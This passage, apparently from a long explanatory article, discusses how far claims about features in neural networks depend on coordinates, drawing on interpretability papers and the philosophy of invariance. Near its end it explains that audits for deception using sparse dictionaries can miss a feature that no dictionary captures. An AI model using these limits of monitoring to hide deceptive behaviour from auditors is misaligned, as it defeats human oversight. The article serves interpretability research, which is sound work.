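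Restricting the maps to rotations removes the guarantee that every algorithm will fit. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability improved and was nearly perfect only after full training. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, though it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way.

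The restriction doesn't remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output.

Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" then has the activation (−2, −1) and "the woman" has (2, −1). Replacing the value along the diagonal direction in "the man" with the value from "the woman" gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. A *parasite feature* is a false match of this kind, which reads one property and writes to a direction that controls another. The model normally uses the number direction,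 unlike the dormant neuron in the copying network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in real models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. So high interchange accuracy is not enough to establish a feature, even with linear maps.

### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check exhaustively.

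They first listed every *circuit*, a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs, and ran each one without the rest of the network. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under exchanges. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

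As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

A network that computes one logic gate has a lot of spare capacity, so these counts don't predict how many explanations a language model would have. Some of the explanations also differ only in which redundant neurons they include. But the matches for two different algorithms can't be dismissed as differences in redundant neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one. They suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out each part of the network.

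They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary, since someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works reliably. Their comparison is to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Physicists have a rule for translating between those two formulations, but nobody has given one for the rival readings of the XOR network.

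### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the claim they want to make and then work out what evidence it requires. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. *Associational* questions are about whether two things occur together, *interventional* questions are about whether changing one changes the other, and *counterfactual* questions are about whether a particular outcome would have been different. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. The table applies these levels to common findings.

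| Finding | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE rebuilds activations from a few latents | A sparse description exists | The latents are the unique set of concepts |
| A description predicts when a latent is active | The description separates active from inactive contexts | The latent causes the behaviour described |
| Exchanging a component changes the output | The component affects the output on the tested prompts | It is necessary, or the only mechanism |
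| A steering vector changes behaviour | The vector gives some control over the behaviour | The model itself uses that vector as a variable |

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They say this often happens because the vocabulary is unsettled, and verbs such as "encodes" can have a causal meaning or a weaker one.

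Even the right kind of evidence may not single out one explanation. For example, different steering vectors can have the same effect on a measured trait. How much this ambiguity matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs activations only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, steering needs the right subspace for a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. A dictionary that is not unique could therefore still be good enough for steering.

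They treat counterfactual claims as especially hard to verify. This is partly easier in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it held fixed. It is still difficult to show that the change altered only the intended concept. In the example with "man" and "woman", the rerun correctly shows that the exchange makes the verb plural, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender to choose verbs.

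### Agreement between separately trained models

A feature shared by separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. For example, Lee and Kondor's monitors for sentiment and toxicity kept most of their accuracy when transferred from Qwen to Mistral, but did little better than chance on a model with random weights, so the shared structure must come largely from training.

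However, training two models separately doesn't make the evidence from them fully independent. Language models learn from overlapping text, and most learn to predict the next word. If two topics usually occur together in that text, both models may represent them along one direction, and their agreement would then be a result of the shared text. Similarly, the four vortex criteria give the same wrong result for flow A because they all use the same instantaneous velocities.

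Lee and Kondor's theorem shows that some agreement at the final layer follows from the outputs alone. Agreement at earlier layers is more informative because no comparable theorem guarantees it.

The method used to compare networks can also make them appear to agree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses causal abstraction to compare networks and notes that a detailed model can be mapped to a simpler one in more than one way. A flexible map could fit two unrelated networks to the same algorithm, as it did with untrained Pythia models. To guard against this, researchers can fit the map on some inputs, test exchanges on new ones, and repeat the procedure with random networks.

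Separating the effect of shared data would require models trained on texts with little in common. Peng and colleagues found matching latents across data sets with no common source, but they changed only the texts used to train the SAEs and kept the same embedding model. The matches therefore don't show that models trained on different texts would learn the same features.

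## What invariance should a claim about features satisfy?

The idea that objective facts are invariant facts comes from geometry and physics. In a 1948 or 1949 lecture, the mathematician Hermann Weyl described objectivity as invariance under a group of *automorphisms*, the one-to-one maps that preserve a given structure. *Weyl’s search for a difference between ‘physical’ and ‘mathematical’ automorphisms* (Scholz, 2015) explains why Weyl thought mathematicians and physicists need different groups.

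Suppose the only basic relation in geometry is congruence, which holds between figures of the same shape and size. Doubling every length turns congruent figures into congruent figures, so it is an automorphism of this geometry, and absolute length is not objective in it. Weyl did not count doubling among the automorphisms of the physical world, because an atom can't be twice its usual size. Mathematicians may choose an even larger group, which leaves fewer objective facts, but physicists have to find out which group nature has.

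Unlike Weyl's physicist, people who study neural networks can work out the symmetry group from the architecture, but they first have to decide what it should preserve. For a residual stream with RMSNorm, the group contains every rotation if it has to preserve the outputs, but only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates if it has to preserve the stored model.

### The group needs its own justification

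The philosopher Robert Nozick turned Weyl's idea into a general theory in *Invariances* (2001). He proposed that a fact is objective because it is invariant under various transformations. He meant this to explain why people can reach objective facts from different angles and agree about them, but cannot change them by wishing.

Colin McGinn, reviewing Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books, objected that what counts as objective would depend on which transformation is chosen. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, and denting it does the reverse, so either property could be called objective or not. McGinn concluded that invariance has nothing essential to do with objectivity, but he accepted one of Nozick's examples. Water freezes at 32 on the Fahrenheit scale and 0 on the centigrade scale, so neither number is a fact about water. Changing the scale changes only the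 description, while denting the bottle changes the bottle, so invariance is a sensible test when the transformations affect only the description.

Earman argues in *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking; Invariance, Conservation Principles, and Objectivity* that a quantity can represent something physical only if it is invariant under *gauge transformations*, which relate different descriptions of the same situation. This condition is useless without a way to identify the gauge transformations, so Earman describes a method that works for most theories in modern physics. By this method, the electric and magnetic fields in electromagnetism are physical, but the potentials from which physicists calculate them are not. The counterpart for a neural network is to check which ways of rewriting the network leave its outputs the same.

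In *Objectivity, invariance, and convention*, Debs and Redhead (2007) argue that a representation can be objective even though it rests partly on convention. They count a feature as objective if it is invariant under the automorphisms of an idealized model of the world. In a symposium on the book, *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (Nounou, Dorato and colleagues, 2010), two contributors reply that almost any property can pass this test if it is built into the model. Debs and Redhead acknowledge the problem. They would judge a model by whether it proves fruitful and generalizes, and they accept that this criterion is fallible.

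A researcher can use the same trick for features, making "only one coordinate is active" objective by declaring that permitted changes must preserve the axes. This is legitimate for a hidden ReLU layer, because ReLU singles out those axes. For a residual stream with absorbed gains, the declaration would just make the claim true by definition.

A quantity can fail an invariance test and still be real. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out that length depends on the observer in relativity theory, yet is neither subjective nor scientifically unimportant. A symmetry leaves an object the same in all relevant respects, and which respects are relevant depends on the problem. For example, the size of one coordinate in the residual stream is irrelevant to what a model outputs, but it matters to an engineer who has to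 store that coordinate in four bits.

### Can the group be too large?

One way to avoid favouring any coordinates is to allow every smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including changes that bend the space. Near a given activation, a layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of how each output responds to each input, describes what the layer does. Changing the coordinates before and after the layer multiplies the Jacobian by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. To first order, the only number that doesn't depend on the coordinates is therefore the rank, which counts the independent directions that affect the next layer. For example, if a layer with 4,096 dimensions passes on only 50 independent directions, this is true in all coordinates.

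Relabelling also leaves some facts about the whole layer unchanged. Suppose one layer sends six inputs to two outputs, three to each, and another sends five inputs to one output and one to the other. No relabelling turns one layer into the other, because relabelling doesn't change how many inputs go to each output. For continuous activations, the corresponding facts are topological, such as whether the activations that lead to a given output form one piece, several pieces or a loop.

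If claims about features had to hold under every change of coordinates, claims about sparsity would fail, because one can always choose coordinates in which a layer's map is sparse. Finding a sparse description would then be no evidence about the network, and dictionary learning would have no justification. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps are unrestricted, almost any algorithm matches any network that performs the task.

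Requiring a claim about features to hold under nonlinear changes of coordinates is too strong for most purposes, because such changes seldom give another network of the same kind. The next layer would have to undo the change, and an ordinary layer can't do that exactly. If the rewritten network must have the same architecture, a typical ReLU layer allows only reordering its neurons and rescaling them by positive factors.

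Exceptions arise when a network has redundant parts. For example, if two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. A claim that one contributes twice as much as the other then describes only how the network divides that sum between them. Trained networks may be close to redundant in this way, since engineers can often remove many neurons with little loss in performance. There may therefore be ways to change a trained network's weights that barely affect its output and that the exact theorems don't cover.

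The structure of the inputs can also restrict the group of coordinate changes under which a claim must be invariant. A transformer keeps a separate activation for each position in the text, so a researcher need not consider changes that mix activations from different positions. Each restriction lets more claims pass the invariance test, so each needs a reason that doesn't depend on the claim being tested.

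### Symmetries that refer to a user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use invariance to define interpretability itself. They argue that a definition is useful only if people can test it and design models to meet it, and they propose four conditions:

- A user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
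- The model keeps only the information that the task needs.
- The model's concepts mean what the user's concepts mean, so "red" applies to the same objects for both.
- The model has a form that the user can reason about.

Three of these conditions refer to a particular person. For example, a student who can reason only with weighted sums can't simulate a model that computes XOR. A researcher who can also reason about lines with a bend can simulate it with the formula *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2 max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. So the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

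A follow-up paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), derives three symmetries from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Other premises would give other theories of interpretability, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives other geometries. The first symmetry requires that any change that increases a concept in the user's judgment also raises the model's score for that concept, though the size of the increase doesn't matter. For example, if the user thinks that enlarging an apple increases its size, then enlarging it must raise the model's score for "size".

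Strictly speaking, the transformations in this condition don't form a symmetry group. A group must contain the transformation that does nothing and the reverse of each of its members, but leaving the apple unchanged doesn't raise the score for size, and shrinking it lowers the score. The condition tests whether a model's concepts move in the same direction as a person's. This kind of agreement is a different sense of objectivity from coordinate independence. Rotating a model's residual stream and converting its concept scores wouldn't affect whether the model meets the condition.

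One of Joshi and colleagues' two objections to the January paper is that it doesn't explain how violating a symmetry leads to a particular failure of an existing method. The follow-up partly addresses this by turning each symmetry into a constraint and measuring how far a model violates it, but measuring a violation doesn't predict a failure. The link between violation and failure is clearer for coordinate independence. The component count that Karasan studied violates rotation invariance, and rotating the models changed about a quarter of the decisions based on it.

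Their other objection is that symmetries based on human concepts create a *streetlight effect*, in which people search only where it is easy to look. They would miss structure that affects a model's behaviour but matches no human concept. This matters most in a safety audit, because a dangerous mechanism may not correspond to any word in the auditor's vocabulary. The symmetry group for a claim about a network should therefore come from the network. A user's vocabulary can then determine which of the facts invariant under that group are worth explaining.

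### Six requirements

The results on coordinates, dictionaries, probes and interventions suggest six requirements for a claim about features. The list is a new synthesis, and the field has not adopted it as a standard.

1. State whether the claim is about the network's outputs, one set of stored weights, or the training process.
2. Name the group of changes that follows from this choice and from the part of the network involved.
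3. Show that the quantity is invariant under the group, or give the rule by which it changes.
4. Vary the choices that are not symmetries, such as the seed, dictionary size, data and probe recipe, and report what stays the same.
5. Check the claim against an effect that doesn't depend on the method that produced it.
6. Claim no more than what survived, even if that is a subspace where one hoped for a direction.

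The first requirement comes before the second so that nobody can choose a group to suit the result. If a claim is about outputs, the group contains every rewriting that preserves them. If it is about one set of stored weights, it may use their axes. If it is about training, the group contains only the rewritings that also preserve the course of training. With Adam, this rules out every rotation except those that reorder the axes or flip their signs. "Training tends to produce extreme values in a few coordinates" is therefore a sensible claim about a network trained with Adam, although those coordinates have no special status in the function the network computes.

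Karasan states that if people interpret a statistic as a property of a model's function, it must have the same value for every rewriting that the architecture allows. This condition covers the first three requirements for such claims. It doesn't apply to a statistic that describes one chosen coordinate system.

The fourth requirement takes more work to meet than the third, because no formula converts the result from one seed or data set into the result from another. Karasan's study is a good example of what to report. It repeated the test with 72 combinations of settings, including different numbers of shuffles and different cut-offs, and rotation still changed the results. Reports on dictionaries should also give the rule for matching latents and the agreement expected by chance, since a looser rule can make the same two dictionaries look much more alike.

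The invariant object is often larger than the one a researcher started with. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different data sets may find different directions for a concept because the concept fills a subspace. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and one data set varies it mainly along the first axis and another along the second. The probes would be close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Both directions are useful, but neither is the concept's only direction, and the claim that holds across both data sets is that the concept occupies the plane.

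For the fifth requirement, researchers can find only the differences that their tests can detect. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetized, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two features may have the same effect in every test researchers have run but differ in one that nobody has tried. A claim should therefore list the interventions and outputs tested.

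The table applies the requirements to six common claims. Its entries are for a neuron in a hidden ReLU layer and a latent from a residual stream with RMSNorm and absorbed gains.

| Claim | Permitted changes | Effect of those changes | Choices to vary | Independent check | Most it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Neuron 17 detects X" | reordering, positive rescaling | the number and units change, the neuron remains | test inputs, definition of X | change the neuron, measure the output | this neuron in this model responds to X on the tested inputs |
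| One SAE latent stands for X | rotations, reflections, one overall scale | its direction follows the rule for vectors | seed, dictionary size, sparsity rule, data | change the latent, compare with random directions | a recurring latent, or the subspace it shares with others |
| A subspace carries X | any that preserve the outputs | it changes with the axes, its dimension doesn't | data, number of dimensions | exchange it between new inputs | X affects the tested outputs through this subspace |
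| A probe scores inputs for X | any that preserve the outputs | same scores if the weights follow the probe rule | recipe, penalty, labels, data | new data, control tasks | X is readable from this layer on such inputs |
| Two probes are at right angles | any that preserve the outputs | same under rotation, different under stretching | inner product, recipe, data | random and nonsense concepts | the angle under a named inner product |
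| A vector steers behaviour | any that preserve the outputs | same effect if the vector follows the steering rule | recipe, strength, prompts | side effects on unrelated text | this vector has this effect, as others may |

The first row changes if "neuron 17" means a coordinate of the residual stream. The group then includes rotations, and a rotated copy of the model has no single coordinate that corresponds to coordinate 17. The claim can still be true of the stored model, but it fails as a claim about the function the model computes.

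Each requirement helps identify different mistakes. We can tell without training another probe that an angle between two probes in an attention head's values fails the third requirement, because stretching the values changes the angle but not the outputs. The dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes could meet the third and fourth requirements and fail only the fifth.

The first three requirements also take little compute to check. For an open model, a researcher can rotate the weights, confirm that the outputs are the same and repeat the measurement, without any training. Varying the seed or the dictionary size means training again each time, which can take a lot of compute for a large SAE. So it makes sense to test claims under changes of coordinates first, and retrain only for those that pass.

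### Where the comparison with fluids fails

A network's coordinates can change in two ways. A researcher may describe the same stored network using new axes, which leaves the network unchanged, much as a change of observer leaves a fluid's flow unchanged. Or someone may rewrite the weights so that the new axes become the stored ones. The new file gives the same outputs but may respond differently to compression or further training. A claim about one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, may therefore properly use that checkpoint's basis.

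"Objective" has one meaning in fluid mechanics, but the relevant group of transformations varies from one part of a neural network to another, so a claim about features is objective only with respect to a stated group.

A further difference concerns time. The four vortex criteria stay the same under a fixed rotation of the axes and change only when the rotation varies with time. Many measurements on networks, such as the number of active coordinates, already change under a fixed rotation. The closest counterpart to a turning observer is a different rotation at each layer, with depth in the role of time. If $h'_\ell = R_\ell h_\ell$, the change from one layer to the next becomes

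$$h'_{\ell+1} - h'_\ell = R_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell) + (R_{\ell+1} - R_\ell)\,h_\ell$$

The last term comes from the turning of the axes, like the extra term in the velocity that a rotating observer measures. For example, an activation of (1, 0) at both layers has not moved, but turning the second layer's axes by 90 degrees changes its coordinates there to (0, 1) or (0, −1), so it appears to have moved by 1.41. In a standard transformer, all layers share the axes of the residual stream, so the last term is zero and the distance the stream moves at each layer is meaningful. In a network without such a stream, each layer can have its neurons in a different order, so the distance depends on that order as well as on the function the network computes.

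The two fields also differ in what evidence can settle a dispute. Particle paths show whether neighbouring fluid stays together, which is close to what people want to know about a vortex. A network's outputs are not enough to show how it computes them, so researchers must rely on interventions, which are harder to interpret.

### Bases computed from the network

Instead of testing findings for dependence on coordinates, one can try to compute a preferred basis from the network itself. Principal components are a simple example, but stretching an axis can change which component is largest. A better approach combines how much the activations vary with how much the next layers respond. Let *C* be the covariance of the activations, and let *G* be the average of *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* is the Jacobian from this layer to a later one. If new coordinates multiply the activations by *A*, then

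$$C' = A\,C\,A^T, \qquad G' = A^{-T} G\,A^{-1}, \qquad C'G' = A\,(CG)\,A^{-1}$$

The eigenvalues of *CG* are therefore the same in all linear coordinates, and its eigenvectors transform as steering vectors do. Suppose the variances along two axes are 4 and 1, and the squared responses are 1 and 9. Principal components rank the first axis higher, while *CG* has eigenvalues of 4 and 9 and ranks the second higher. Tripling the first coordinate changes its variance to 36 and its squared response to 1/9, but the eigenvalues are still 4 and 9.

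The *local interaction basis* (2024) combines variance and response in roughly this way. Like the repairs to vortex criteria, it replaces one choice with others. The data set affects both *C* and *G*. *G* also depends on how lengths are measured at the later layer, so stretching that layer can change the basis at this one. If two eigenvalues are equal, the directions within their plane remain arbitrary. A basis has only as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so it can't give each of five features in a plane its own direction.

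*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights instead of the activations. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the network's weights, with only a few pieces needed for any one input. In the simplest case, each piece of a weight matrix reads along one direction *v* and writes along another direction *u*:

$$W = \sum_i u_i v_i^T = UV^T = (UM)(VM^{-T})^T$$

Changing the coordinates causes no problem here, because the reading directions follow the rule for probes and the writing directions follow the rule for steering vectors. But the last expression shows that any invertible matrix *M* gives another set of pieces with the same sum. Researchers have to select one set by requiring that each input need few pieces, much as they use sparsity to select a dictionary. They choose the data, the test for whether an input needs a piece, and the measure of simplicity. A piece's rank is the same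 in all linear coordinates, while the sum of its squared entries stays the same only under rotation.

A third option is to remove the freedom during training. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) study small transformers that learn to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt. The correct answer doesn't depend on the order of a point's coordinates or the numbering of the classes, so they shuffled both at random inside every layer during training and undid the shuffle afterwards. They used a new shuffle on every run so that a layer couldn't rely on the position of a coordinate. A fixed shuffle would have had no effect, because the weights could absorb it.

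The weights of the shuffled models had a much more regular pattern, which Lutz and colleagues used to derive an explicit formula for each layer. Points attend to one another according to how similar their features and labels are, and each point then moves towards the points it attends to. Averaged over five training runs, the probabilities that the shuffled and ordinary models gave to the correct class agreed closely on 10,000 tasks (*R*² above 0.98).

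The symmetry is again a choice. Lutz and colleagues enforced only reordering, although rotating all the points and the directions that define the classes would also leave the correct answers unchanged. This seems not to matter much here, because the formula uses only dot products between feature vectors, which rotations don't change. A more serious limit is that the method explains a newly trained model rather than the original. Lutz and colleagues checked that the two kinds of model respond similarly to changes in the prompt, which is good evidence of a shared strategy but can't prove that they compute their answers in the same way. The models also had only one attention head per layer and no MLPs or normalization. Few tasks for a large language model have symmetries that anyone can write down.

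### When a decomposition need not be unique

Someone who only wants a working tool may see no need for any of this. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. Suppose that in the training data, harmful requests always activate both of two coordinates and harmless requests activate neither. The probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all separate the two kinds of request perfectly, but they give a new request with the activation (0, 1) different scores of 0, 1 and 0.5. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures of this kind, including probes that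 stop working on new kinds of text and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question.

The pragmatic reply is therefore right for uses in which people can test the result directly on the inputs that matter. A monitor for one model doesn't have to be unique if it accurately scores the traffic it will be used on, and neither does a steering vector if it has the desired effect without unacceptable side effects. Similarly, in exploration, if a latent in one dictionary leads an auditor to a case of deception, and the auditor confirms the case by other means, it doesn't matter that another dictionary lacks the latent.

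A developer can even make use of the lack of uniqueness by training several equally good tools. Where their results differ, as they do for the activation (0, 1), the training data didn't determine the answer, so the developer knows to collect more examples or ask a person.

Other uses do depend on uniqueness. A count of a model's features means little if another dictionary of equal quality gives a different count. Claiming that a feature persisted from one checkpoint to the next requires a way to tell a change in the model from a change in the dictionary. Deleting a single fact requires knowing which dictionary elements belong only to that fact.

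Showing that a model lacks a feature is the most demanding use of a dictionary. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary hasn't shown that the model lacks the feature, since another dictionary may contain one. Finding nothing in ten dictionaries would be better evidence, but all ten could miss a feature that is rare or that has no direction of its own.
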